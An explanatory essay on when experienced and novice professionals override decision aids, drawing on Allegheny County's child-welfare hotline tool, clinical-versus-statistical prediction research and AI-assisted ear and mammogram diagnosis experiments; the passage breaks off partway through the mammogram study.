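# Experienced and novice decision-makers and their disagreements with a decision aid

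## What it means to disagree with a decision aid

A decision aid is a rule, a statistical score or an AI system that gives a person a prediction or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Judges use decision aids when setting bail, doctors when reading scans, and social workers when answering child-abuse hotlines. An override is a final decision that goes against the aid's recommendation. Hospitals and public agencies keep a person in charge partly because they hope that person will catch the aid's mistakes. It is hard to establish whether experienced staff are best at this, as one might expect, because people override aids for both good and bad reasons, and the record of the decision looks the same either way.

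Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a screening tool for its hotline workers in 2016. When a teacher or relative calls with a concern, the worker questions the caller, looks the family up in the county's databases and writes a report. This takes 25 to 35 minutes on average, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022). After entering the details of the referral, the worker sees a risk score from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest). She then recommends that the agency investigate ("screen in") or drop the matter ("screen out"), and a supervisor makes the final decision. If the score is 19 but she heard nothing on the call that warrants a visit, she may recommend dropping the report. If her supervisor agrees, the two of them have overridden the tool.

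A doctor may instead see the AI's diagnosis only after she has examined a scan and settled on her own. If the two differ, she can keep her answer or switch. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites some hospital deployments in which clinicians rejected the AI's recommendation when it conflicted with their first judgement, and patient outcomes did not change.

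An observer can tell whether the advice changed the doctor's mind because she committed to a judgement before seeing it. This is harder to tell for the screener, who wrote down no verdict before the number appeared. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real workplaces resemble the screener's, and that people asked for a first judgement may cling to it.

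### Four outcomes

For a yes-or-no decision there are only four ways things can go.

| | The aid was right | The aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Correct decision | Over-reliance: wrong decision |
| **The person overrides it** | Under-reliance: wrong decision | Corrective override: correct decision |

Over-reliance is following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) illustrates under-reliance with a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis and so risks a preventable death. A corrective override is an override made when the aid is wrong. With more than two options, it may still produce a wrong answer, because a doctor can replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

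Researchers agree more on the table than on the terms. Schoeffer and colleagues also apply "over-reliance" to a person's whole record, so that someone over-relies if she follows the aid more often than it is right. By that definition, someone who follows a 70%-accurate aid 70% of the time neither over-relies nor under-relies, even if all her overrides were mistakes.

Studies that record a person's first judgement count differently again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply thought the same. Among cases of initial disagreement, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of wrong AI answers that the user switched to, and under-reliance as the share of correct AI answers that the user refused to switch to. A 30% over-reliance rate therefore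 means that users switched in 30% of the cases where they first disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, not in 30% of all decisions.

Risk scores fit the table badly because many of them don't correspond to a clear recommendation. A 19 can be treated as a recommendation to investigate, particularly in Allegheny, where under the rules of the period Cheng and Chouldechova studied, only a supervisor could screen out a family whose score for out-of-home placement reached 18. A 10 implies no clear recommendation. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. A single outcome also can't prove a score wrong. If six in ten families with a given score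 have no further trouble, the score may still be accurate for all ten. Researchers therefore often measure tracking, which is how strongly a person's decisions rise and fall with the aid's score. When tracking is weak, the disagreement is spread over many cases and can't be traced to a single override.

### Experience and expertise

Experience is time in the job, number of cases handled, or professional grade. Expertise is a demonstrated ability to judge cases better than others, which researchers have to check against outcomes or a reference standard. The literature often treats the two as the same. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of clinicians working with AI, of which 34 examined expertise. The studies typically separated experts from non-experts by years of experience or level of training, with cutoffs that differed from study to study.

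Years in the job are an easy measure of experience to collect, but they leave out a lot, especially whether the person learned how her cases turned out. A screener who decides not to pursue a report may never hear about that family again, so she may not learn much from ten years of such decisions.

A clinician's grade, which in American medicine runs from student through resident and attending physician to subspecialist, reflects both assessed training and authority. An attending may override an AI that a resident doubts just as much, because nobody will ask the attending to explain the decision. Grade also indicates expertise only within a particular field, so a senior cardiologist has little expertise in judging a skin lesion.

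Some researchers measure experience by counting cases. Cheng and Chouldechova classed a screener as a regular only if she had handled at least 300 referrals, and called everyone else "temp". The temp group included 49 of the 76 screeners and took about a quarter of the referrals. Counting cases ignores their difficulty. Supervisors in the county said they sometimes give more complex cases to more experienced screeners, so two screeners who have each handled 300 referrals may have learned different things.

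The same study divided its regulars by whether they had done the job before the tool arrived. The 11 senior screeners had handled at least 300 referrals before its introduction and at least 300 after; the 16 juniors had started later. This split is better than years alone for studying what experience adds, because it picks out people who learned to judge a call with no score on the screen. But the seniors also had longer careers and had stayed in an occupation with high turnover, so the split doesn't isolate the effect of having learned without the tool. Cheng and Chouldechova themselves propose splitting experience into years with the tool and years without it. Screeners can't always say whether they have worked without it, however. When Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, asked nine Allegheny screeners whether they ever had,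 one was unsure.

Measured accuracy is the only item on the list that captures expertise itself. To measure it, a researcher gives people cases with known answers, withholds the aid and marks the results. But known answers can be hard to get. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good record of which children had been maltreated, and they say that they studied patterns in decisions and could not assess the quality of those decisions. The problem is more acute in bail decisions, where researchers can observe reoffending only among the people whom judges released. This is called the selective labels problem. Even with good answers, skill at unaided judgement may differ from skill at spotting the aid's errors. For example, a radiologist who excels on exactly the same images as the AI has little to add to it.

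### Why people override

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing the nine screeners and four supervisors. They found four influences on how much staff relied on the score: what workers knew that was not in the model, what they believed about the tool, pressure from the organisation, and a mismatch between what the tool predicts and what the workers were trying to decide. Simple error is a fifth explanation, but interviews will tend to undercount it because people seldom report their own mistakes.

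The explanation most flattering to the decision-maker is contextual knowledge, which is information relevant to the outcome that the person has and the model's inputs lack. One screener described a family whose high score seemed to come mainly from the data including the child's father. She knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and there was no other sign of immediate danger, so the staff overrode the score. A rare, decisive fact like this is called a broken-leg cue, after an example by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Staff also investigated a family with a low score because the caller had given worrying details about a visiting relative who was not in the tool's records. But some of what passes for contextual knowledge is inference. For example, screeners discounted repeat reports that they took for retaliation between feuding parents, and a screener can be wrong about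 a caller's motives.

Sometimes the person and the model are assessing different things. The Allegheny score estimates the longer-term risk of another referral or of removal from the home, while workers, as Cheng and Chouldechova note, may attend more to imminent danger. If a worker screens out a referral that scored 19 because no child is in immediate danger, she and the score may both be right. An analyst who judges her decision by the outcome the model predicts will still record an error. The analyst will also record an error if the worker accepts the forecast but weighs the mistakes differently, because she thinks missing an abused child is far worse than investigating a family that didn't need it.

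Some disagreements come from error or inconsistency. A screener may overlook a line in the file, or she may be tired and decide a referral the opposite way from how she would have on an easier afternoon. Allegheny County adopted its tool partly to make decisions more consistent, so its managers evidently thought they were inconsistent before.

Researchers study distrust of algorithms under the name algorithm aversion. Cheng and Chouldechova report that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues used the term in 2015 for people's reduced willingness to rely on an algorithm's predictions after seeing it err. Writers also use it more loosely for any reluctance to take advice from a machine. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which clinicians accepted advice more often when told that it came from another human, a difference that is hard to explain by anything the clinicians knew about the patient.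 But wariness alone is little evidence of unreasonable distrust, because a person who has noticed that an aid often fails on a certain kind of case is right to discount its advice there.

Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to accept an aid's output instead of checking for oneself because the output comes from an automated system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these things, treats it as one possible cause of over-reliance, alongside complacency. Jackson and colleagues found two studies that did not separate the cause from the outcome, and labelled the rate at which clinicians agreed with incorrect advice "over-reliance" or "automation bias". That rate includes both a resident who would have missed the tumour without any AI and one who saw it but changed her mind because of the AI's advice.

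Finally, organisations put pressure on decision-makers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that the county's guidelines strongly encouraged screeners to send the highest-scoring families for investigation, and that a supervisor who wanted to drop such a case had to go through a formal override procedure. Pressure of this kind mostly reduces overrides, so some of the decisions in the top row of the table came from people who disagreed with the aid but decided that an override was not worth the paperwork.

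### What an override rate leaves open

Managers can count overrides without waiting for any outcome, which makes the rate an attractive statistic. The trouble is partly arithmetical. Schoeffer and colleagues write each cell of the table as a share of all decisions, and two identities follow:

- override rate = corrective overrides + overrides of correct advice
- final accuracy − the aid's accuracy = corrective overrides − overrides of correct advice

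The override rate is the sum of two quantities, the overrides that correct the aid's mistakes and those that replace its right answers with wrong ones, while the benefit or harm depends on the difference between them. In one worked example, an aid is right in seven of ten decisions, and a person overrides it three times. Her override rate is 30% wherever those overrides fall. If all three fall on the aid's mistakes, she gets all ten decisions right. If two do, she gets eight, and if only one does, six. If none does, she gets four, which is worse than tossing a coin.

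How often a person overrides an aid shows whether her overrides do more good than harm only if the rate is extreme and the aid's accuracy is known. If the aid is right 90% of the time, overriding it can correct at most 10% of decisions. A person who overrides it more than 20% of the time must therefore be spoiling more decisions than she corrects.

Splitting the override rate by whether the advice was correct helps a great deal. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 online participants judged used-car prices with AI advice that was correct 75% of the time. Some also saw the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. When those assessments agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, although it was no more likely to be right. The override rate alone would have shown only that they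 trusted the system more, but the split showed that they had become no better at telling good advice from bad. The split also guards against reading too much into a person's mistakes. Suppose an aid is right in 75 cases out of 100, and a person rejects 10 of its 25 wrong answers and 15 of its 75 correct ones. Because the aid is usually right, most of her overrides are mistakes, even though she is twice as likely to reject bad advice as good. She makes 70 correct decisions, when always following the aid would have given her 75. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends evaluating responses to correct and incorrect AI output separately, because resisting the AI helps when it is wrong and does harm when it is right.

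Even the full table doesn't show why people override the aid. Someone who hates the software and rejects all its output will make a corrective override every time it errs, even if they know nothing about the cases.

Suppose a hotline's records show that senior screeners override the tool in 20% of referrals and newcomers in 10%. The seniors may know more about the families. They may give more weight to immediate danger and less to what happens over the next year, or they may have lost trust in the tool after watching it fail in its first months. Supervisors may also be giving them the calls on which the score is least informative, or questioning their recommendations less than a newcomer's. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence about which referrals the screeners override. Overrides based on knowledge of the families should be concentrated in cases where the tool was wrong,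 whereas overrides based on general distrust would occur whether it was right or wrong. A sudden drop in overrides at a score of 18, where the rules change, would suggest pressure to follow the tool. Inconsistency is harder to detect, because the direct test is to have the same screener judge the same referral twice without recognising it, and a working hotline has little reason to arrange that.

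## Why experience might justify disagreement, and when it does not

Doubts about experienced judgement predate AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In the clinical method, a professional studies the facts and reaches a conclusion in her head. In the statistical method, an equation or table combines the facts, and anyone who uses it gets the same answer. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. In all of them the statistical method did at least as well as the professionals, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Meehl had originally counted one study in the clinicians' favour, but a later check of its statistics showed a tie.

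The professionals in these studies often had more information than the equation. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors' predictions of incoming students' grades were compared with those of an equation. The equation used only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

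The equation's inputs could be a professional's impressions. Wittman's 1941 scale predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy by adding up 30 ratings, some as speculative as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" character. It correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52% in conference. The impressions evidently helped predict remission, and adding them up by rule worked better than discussing them.

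One reason experience may not justify disagreement is that people are inconsistent. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher, Goldberg, then built an equation for each clinician that imitated how she weighted the test's 11 scales. On new patients, the equation was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Since it was based entirely on her judgments, its advantage must have come from applying her weights the same way every time. But the clinicians had only the test profiles to go on, so the study couldn't show what they might have gained from information that the equation lacked.

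### The broken leg

Meehl thought that a professional should sometimes overrule the equation. In his best-known example, an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but his doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate. The equation may be good, but its data included too few people with a freshly broken leg to estimate the effect. A person can judge the effect without that data because she knows how a broken leg changes someone's plans for the evening.

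Clinicians liked this example, and many took it as permission to trust their judgement whenever a case looked unusual. The standard reply is that people find too many such exceptions. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that when clinicians are free to depart from a formula, they introduce more errors than they correct. Almost any file contains something odd, and it's easy to construct a story in which it matters. A broken leg is different because the fact is beyond dispute and nearly settles the question by itself. The Allegheny screener who knew that a child's father was in jail had a fact close to that standard, whereas a screener who thinks a caller sounds vindictive has much weaker grounds for disagreeing.

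As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. After the field tests and an interview, he felt that he knew each candidate and could tell how the candidate would do in combat. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure that he understood each new candidate. He named this the illusion of validity.

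### Counting the cost of extra overrides

A hypothetical example shows how much damage a few unnecessary exceptions can do. Suppose an aid accurately rates 1,000 cases at 30% risk, so 300 of them end badly. The aid advises against action at that level of risk. In 50 of the cases there is a cue that isn't available to the aid, and 40 of those 50 end badly. An error is either a bad outcome that the worker failed to act on or an unnecessary action, and for now both count equally.

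| What the worker does | Overrides | Bad outcomes caught | Needless actions | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Overrides only on the cue | 50 | 40 | 10 | 270 |
| Overrides 50 cases at random | 50 | 15 | 35 | 320 |
| Overrides on the cue and in 100 other cases | 150 | 67.4 | 82.6 | about 315 |

(The figures in the last two rows are averages, on the assumption that the worker picks the additional cases blindly.)

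The workers in the second and third rows both override 5% of cases, but one removes 30 errors and the other adds 20.

The worker in the last row recognises the cue as reliably as the one in the second, but she also overrides the aid in cases without the cue. Of these 950 cases, 260 (about 27%) end badly. If she overrides 100 of them, she catches about 27 bad outcomes and takes about 73 needless actions, a net increase of about 45 errors. This exceeds the 30 errors she saved, and she would have broken even at about 66 extra overrides. Overall, 45% of her overrides are corrective, which is better than the 30% she would get by chance but below the 50% needed for overrides to do more good than harm.

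That threshold changes if one error is worse than the other. Suppose the agency regards a missed bad outcome as twice as serious as a needless action. The aid's advice is still sound, because at those weights action is worthwhile only when the risk is above one in three. But always following the aid now loses 600 points, overriding only on the cue loses 530, and overriding on the cue and in 100 other cases loses about 548. The worker with the excess overrides now does better than the aid, though not as well as if she overrode only on the cue. In child protection, an analyst therefore can't say whether a worker's overrides have cancelled out the benefit of her knowledge until someone has set these weights.

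To do better than the aid, a worker has to notice the cue and also accept the aid's recommendation in most other cases. Experience might help with only one of these. It might even make the second harder, if a long career has given her more ways to explain why a family is an exception.

### How much accuracy improves with experience

Grove and Meehl summarise 136 studies, many more than Meehl had in 1954, with forecasts by psychologists, doctors, social workers, parole boards and others. They counted one side as better only if the gap was roughly as large as that between being right 50% and 60% of the time. The formula did better in 64 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and the two were about even in 64. (Kahneman and Klein give 63, 8 and 65, from the full report of the same analysis in 2000.) In most of the studies the professionals had all the formula's information and more, and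 the formula never had more than they did. The eight studies in which the professionals did better had no profession or subject in common, so Grove and Meehl could not identify a type of case in which clinicians should be left to decide alone.

They also found that experience and years of professional schooling made little or no difference to how well clinicians did against the formula.

This is strong evidence against replacing a formula with an experienced person, but weaker evidence against letting her override it. The studies compared a person working alone with a formula working alone, across all cases. Someone who has the formula's answer needs only to spot the cases where it is wrong, and a person who does worse than the formula overall may still know something useful about a few cases. For instance, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic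 Decision Making*, found that emergency doctors could often tell high-risk from low-risk patients among those whom a standard score had rated the same.

Spengler, White and colleagues (2009) compared more and less experienced clinicians in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, which pooled research from 1970 to 1996 on 4,607 clinicians' judgements in mental health, such as diagnosis, prognosis and treatment. Those with more clinical or educational experience were more accurate by 0.12 of a standard deviation. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a more experienced clinician picked at random would be more accurate than a less experienced one about 53 times in 100. An update covering research from 1997 to 2010 and 6,685 clinicians put the difference at 0.16, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.26. The effect of experience is probably real, but it's far too small to justify deferring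 to a colleague because she has been in the job longer.

The average may understate what complete beginners have to learn. Critics often complain that this research compares people within a narrow range of experience, such as advanced trainees with qualified staff. One of the largest effects in Spengler and colleagues' collection came from a 1988 study by Lambert and Wertheimer, who compared people with no clinical experience to people with a great deal. The gap was 1.71 standard deviations, which would put the average experienced person ahead of about 96% of the beginners. This result fits the idea that people improve quickly at first and then level off, though one study can't establish a learning curve. If that idea is right, the results of comparing novices with veterans will depend heavily on whether "novice" means someone in her first week or her second year.

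The evidence on doctors outside mental health is not much more encouraging. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on how the quality of doctors' care varies with their years in practice, found only one study (2%) in which performance rose with experience on every outcome. It concluded that doctors who have practised longer may be at risk of giving worse care. The survey covered 59 articles, according to a summary by NEJM, and the measures included medical knowledge and adherence to recommended standards for diagnosis and treatment. But standards change, and a doctor who trained 30 years ago may follow old ones and still be good at noticing that something is wrong with a patient. The survey is therefore better evidence of how well doctors keep up to date than of their skill at judging when to override a decision aid.

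*A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* pooled 36 studies in which 1,485 clinicians rated their confidence in their judgements. More confident judgements were only slightly more accurate. This suggests that a manager has only weak grounds for trusting an override because the person making it feels sure.

### Recognising a case

All this is hard to reconcile with the evidence that some experienced people see things that others miss. Klein's research began with firefighting commanders, who have no time to list their options. He and his colleagues expected the commanders to compare two courses of action, but they usually thought of only one. A commander recognised the fire as a type he knew, which brought a plausible action to mind, and he then imagined carrying it out. If it seemed likely to work, he did it. If not, he adjusted it or moved on to the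 next most plausible action. Klein named this process recognition-primed decision making. Research on chess had already produced the same idea. Chase and Simon estimated that masters learn to recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces.

Experts may be unable to say what they noticed. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them in detail about particular incidents and identified a set of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. If a hospital had been using a risk score based on textbook signs and laboratory results, one of these nurses would have had good grounds for overriding it but would have struggled to give a persuasive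 written reason.

Once researchers had put the cues into words, however, they taught them to new nurses. After a week's instruction, a novice may recognise some of what a veteran took years to learn. If staff recorded the cues, a hospital could also add them to the model, which would reduce the veteran's advantage over it.

Medical educators call the disease patterns a doctor has stored "illness scripts". Each script covers what a disease usually looks like, who tends to get it and how it progresses. When a patient fits a familiar script, the doctor recalls it almost without thinking, as the medical educator Andrew Parsons explains in CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*. She can then attend to whatever doesn't fit, such as a recent trip abroad or an unusual exposure at work. Parsons accepts that AI is also good at matching symptoms to diseases. If so,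 a doctor's scripts will add little when she and the aid are matching the same symptoms, and her disagreement is worth most when it rests on a detail that doesn't fit the script. Scripts can also mislead. Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues, in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, review the harmful effects of accumulated experience as well as the quick, accurate recognition it allows.

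Parsons also imagines two men of 68 with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. One is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a cancer untreated. The other, Tomas, has advanced heart failure and has watched a friend suffer through radiation. The first chooses treatment, and Tomas's doctor recommends monitoring. An aid that used only the biopsy results would give both men the same advice, and one of the doctors would have to override it. But Tomas's doctor relies on years of looking after him, not on seniority, and a more senior colleague who had just met Tomas wouldn't know about the friend.

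### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein found that they agreed about most of this. They argue that two conditions must hold before anyone should trust a professional's intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable connection to what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

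A burning building gives some warning before it collapses, so a fire commander can learn the signs. Long-range political forecasting offers no such signs, so practice does not help. The political scientist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' predictions of political events and found them no more accurate over the long term than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls such environments wicked, and his best example is an early twentieth-century physician who infected patients on his ward with typhoid while trying to predict who would develop it. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so the cases he caused made his predictions seem accurate.

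The psychologist James Shanteau had looked for similar conditions by comparing professions. He found good performance among livestock judges, test pilots, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and accountants, and poor performance among clinical psychologists, stockbrokers, personnel selectors and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) suggests that researchers reached opposite conclusions about experts because those who were unimpressed had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, while those who were impressed had studied fields such as physics.

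Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill at some parts of a job but not others, and they think most professionals have it. An auditor may be excellent at checking accounts receivable but poor at detecting fraud. She has difficulty telling where her skill stops because a hunch about fraud feels much like a hunch about accounts receivable.

They add that experts can be good at noticing that a case is abnormal, because they compare it with the many others they have seen, but that people are generally poor at telling which of their own intuitions are sound. "I have never seen a fracture like this in a child who can't walk yet" is therefore a better reason for an override than "I'm sure about this one". Someone should still check how often the unusual cases turn out as the expert expects, because people readily treat cases as exceptions.

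Formulas have their clearest advantage where cues are weak and outcomes noisy, because they detect faint regularities and apply them consistently. Experience teaches people least under those same conditions, so there is less reason to hope that experienced staff will correct an aid there. Still, a field that is unpredictable overall can contain a few nearly decisive facts. A formula may also become outdated when conditions change, or it may omit an important variable, so Kahneman and Klein want people to keep supervising it.

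### Radiology and child protection

Reading scans and screening child-abuse calls differ greatly on the task characteristics Shanteau identified. The table applies some of these characteristics to the two jobs, but the entries are not Shanteau's.

| What favours expertise | Reading a scan | Screening a call |
|---|---|---|
| The material stays still | The image doesn't change | The family's situation can change within days |
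| The judgement is about things, not behaviour | Mostly tissue and bone | What adults will do to a child |
| Similar tasks recur | Many images of the same body part | Many calls, but about very different families |
| Feedback is available | Biopsies, surgery and later scans, for some patients | Little or none after a report is dropped |

A radiologist's job resembles that of the photo interpreters on Shanteau's list of good performers, and Kahneman and Klein class medicine in general as an environment of fairly high validity. Even so, she can learn about her false alarms more easily than about her misses. If she reports a suspicious mass, a biopsy may settle the matter within weeks. If she misses one, the patient may come back a year later or go to another hospital, and she may never find out. She would learn more in a department that sent her the cases in which she had missed a cancer than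 from several more years of reading scans without that feedback.

Radiologists learn from large numbers of similar images with known diagnoses. Developers need the same kind of data to train an AI, so the AI may learn the same signs as the radiologist. A radiologist can add more to the AI's reading when she knows something from outside the image, for example that the shadow on the lung is where a surgeon operated last spring, or when the image is of a rare kind that hardly appeared in the training data. But rare cases give her little practice too, so outside knowledge is the safer ground for disagreeing.

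A hotline screener has much worse conditions for learning to forecast. She may hear nothing more about the reports she drops, and that silence could mean that the child is safe or that nobody has noticed any harm. When she sends a family for investigation, the investigation alters what happens. Caseworkers may arrange help that prevents harm, and then a correct warning looks like a false alarm. They may also find problems that they would have found in many other homes had they visited, and the screener then hears that she was right, much as the physician with the unwashed hands did.

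A model trained on the agency's records has the same problem, because removal from the home, one of the outcomes the Allegheny tool predicts, is partly the agency's own decision. But the model has the advantage of using records that follow thousands of families over a long period, more than any screener can remember.

Screening also involves several tasks, and the feedback is worse for some than for others. A screener can learn within minutes whether a follow-up question gets a reluctant caller to say more. If investigators tell her what they found, she can learn within days whether she was right that a child was in immediate danger. She gets almost no such feedback about what happens to the family over the next year or two. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, her experience should count for more when she overrides a score because she uncovered an immediate danger on the call than when she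 overrides it because of a feeling about how the family will fare.

The father in jail fits the first description. A new screener who had known he was in jail would probably have discounted the score as a veteran would, since it takes no special skill to see that he was unlikely to hurt a child at home. The veteran may be better at finding out that he is in jail, because she has learned to ask who is living in the house now.

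## Experiments that give experienced and inexperienced people the same advice

In an experiment, researchers can give experienced and inexperienced people the same cases with the same advice. Hotline records don't allow such a direct comparison, because a veteran and a newcomer seldom handle the same call. The researchers usually also know the right answers, so they can tell which overrides corrected bad advice. Most of these experiments come from medicine, where a researcher can show one scan to dozens of doctors.

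### How often experienced clinicians agree with an AI

A review by Jackson and colleagues found 11 studies of whether expertise changes how clinicians use an AI's advice. In four of them, experts agreed with the AI less often than novices did, or moved their decisions less towards its advice. The other seven found no clear relation, but the review's citations identify only three of them, so the count is hard to check. Attitudes differed more consistently. In four of the five studies that measured them, experts trusted the AI less than novices did or thought it less helpful.

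A study may find no clear relation with experience only because it had too few people. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports an experiment in which 42 intermediate and senior orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases, first alone and then with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The benefit did not differ significantly by seniority, but the researchers warn that they may have had too few doctors to detect a difference.

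Agreement is also a poor measure of influence. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and that a specialist working alone would get 85 right and a student 60. The specialist would give the same answer as the AI in at least 75 cases without seeing its advice. If she and the student both agree with the AI in 90 cases after seeing its advice, their agreement rates are the same, but the student has probably changed many more answers. Of the 18 studies in the review that recorded clinicians' actions, eight measured agreement.

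Seventeen studies compared how much accuracy experts and non-experts gained from the AI. The gain was similar in nine, larger for non-experts in six and larger for experts in two. Non-experts usually have more room to improve, so we would expect them to gain more in at least some studies.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that clinicians' trust in AI may be about right on average, because experienced clinicians, who have the least to gain from it, also trust it least. They add that individual clinicians often can't tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. So whether an expert benefits from accepting less advice, both correct and incorrect, depends on how accurate she is compared with the AI.

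The review excluded studies with fewer than 30 decision-makers. Some smaller studies are still useful because they report enough detail to separate overrides of wrong advice from overrides of correct advice.

### Ear specialists and an AI that is usually right

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 clinicians at a Seoul hospital to diagnose 100 images of the ear. For each image, the main question was whether the eardrum was perforated, had fluid behind it, or showed neither condition. The clinicians answered first without AI, then three months later with an AI's prediction on the screen. The AI gave no explanation or confidence level. Its prediction on the main question was correct for 95 of the 100 images.

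In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the clinician's first answer differed from the AI's.

| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| First answer differed from the AI's | 76 of 300 | 187 of 500 | 236 of 500 |
| Then accepted the AI's answer | 50 (65.8%) | 157 (84.0%) | 188 (79.7%) |
| Rejected it | 26 | 30 | 48 |
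| Rejections that were right | 11 (42%) | 14 (47%) | 8 (17%) |
| Accuracy with the AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

The professors accepted the AI's answer least often, but only 11 of their 26 rejections were right. Most rejections were wrong in every group (71 of 104 overall), and every group would have scored higher by copying the AI. The senior residents started almost 14 points behind the professors and finished 4 points ahead of them.

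The juniors rejected the AI's answer somewhat more often than the senior residents did, and with much worse results. The least experienced staff therefore did not always defer to the AI in this experiment.

These counts are small. The 95% confidence interval for the professors' 42% runs from about 26% to 61%, even if their 26 rejections are treated as independent, which is generous because only three professors made them. The AI was also wrong on only five images, so all 33 correct rejections concern the same five ears. A different five might have produced a different ranking.

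With that caution, the counts suggest that experience helped people to resist bad advice. In cases where a clinician first disagreed with a wrong AI answer, then either adopted it or gave the right diagnosis, professors gave the right diagnosis in 11 of 13, senior residents in 14 of 19 and juniors in 8 of 17. But the professors also rejected up to 15 of 63 correct suggestions (24%), compared with at most 10% for senior residents and 18% for juniors. (These are upper limits because in a few cases the clinician and the AI may both have been wrong.) Since the AI was nearly always right, the professors lost more by rejecting its good advice than they gained by spotting its mistakes.

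In 33 cases, a clinician first gave the right answer without the AI, then gave a wrong one three months later even though the AI's advice matched the first answer. Yi and colleagues attribute these changes to ordinary variation in how a person reads the same image twice. Some apparent acceptances and rejections of the AI's advice were therefore probably changes of mind that would have happened anyway. All the clinicians read the images without the AI first, so any learning over the three months would make the AI look more helpful than it was.

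The way the researchers chose the images probably also reduced the professors' advantage. Two ear specialists had labelled every image, and the study used only those on which they agreed, which removed the ambiguous cases where a professor's experience might have helped most. The professors also saw only the images, so the study tested only how well they read them, whereas radiologists given patients' histories may know something that the AI does not.

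### Mammograms

Overriding an aid reduces a clinician's accuracy less when she is about as accurate as the aid. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, had 17 radiologists in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. They read all the mammograms without AI, then again with it after a month's break. The AI highlighted suspicious areas and gave each a risk score, and the researchers counted a score above a chosen cutoff as a finding of cancer. The AI was only slightly more accurate than the consultants but clearly more accurate than the residents.

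Where the reader and the AI disagreed, the four consultants were right in 145 of 319 readings (45%), the four senior residents in 142 of 380 (37%) and the nine junior residents in 278 of 838 (33%).

Only a reading made with the AI's help can contain an override. Goh and colleagues do not say whether these readings were made with its help, but their other figures make it possible to work this out. All the radiologists read the same mammograms, so the number of cancers that the AI missed must be the same when calculated from any grade's results. Using the radiologists' accuracy with AI, the number is 51 for all three grades. Using their accuracy without AI, it is about 56, 73 and 63, which can't be right. The disagreements must therefore have remained after the radiologists had seen the AI's output.

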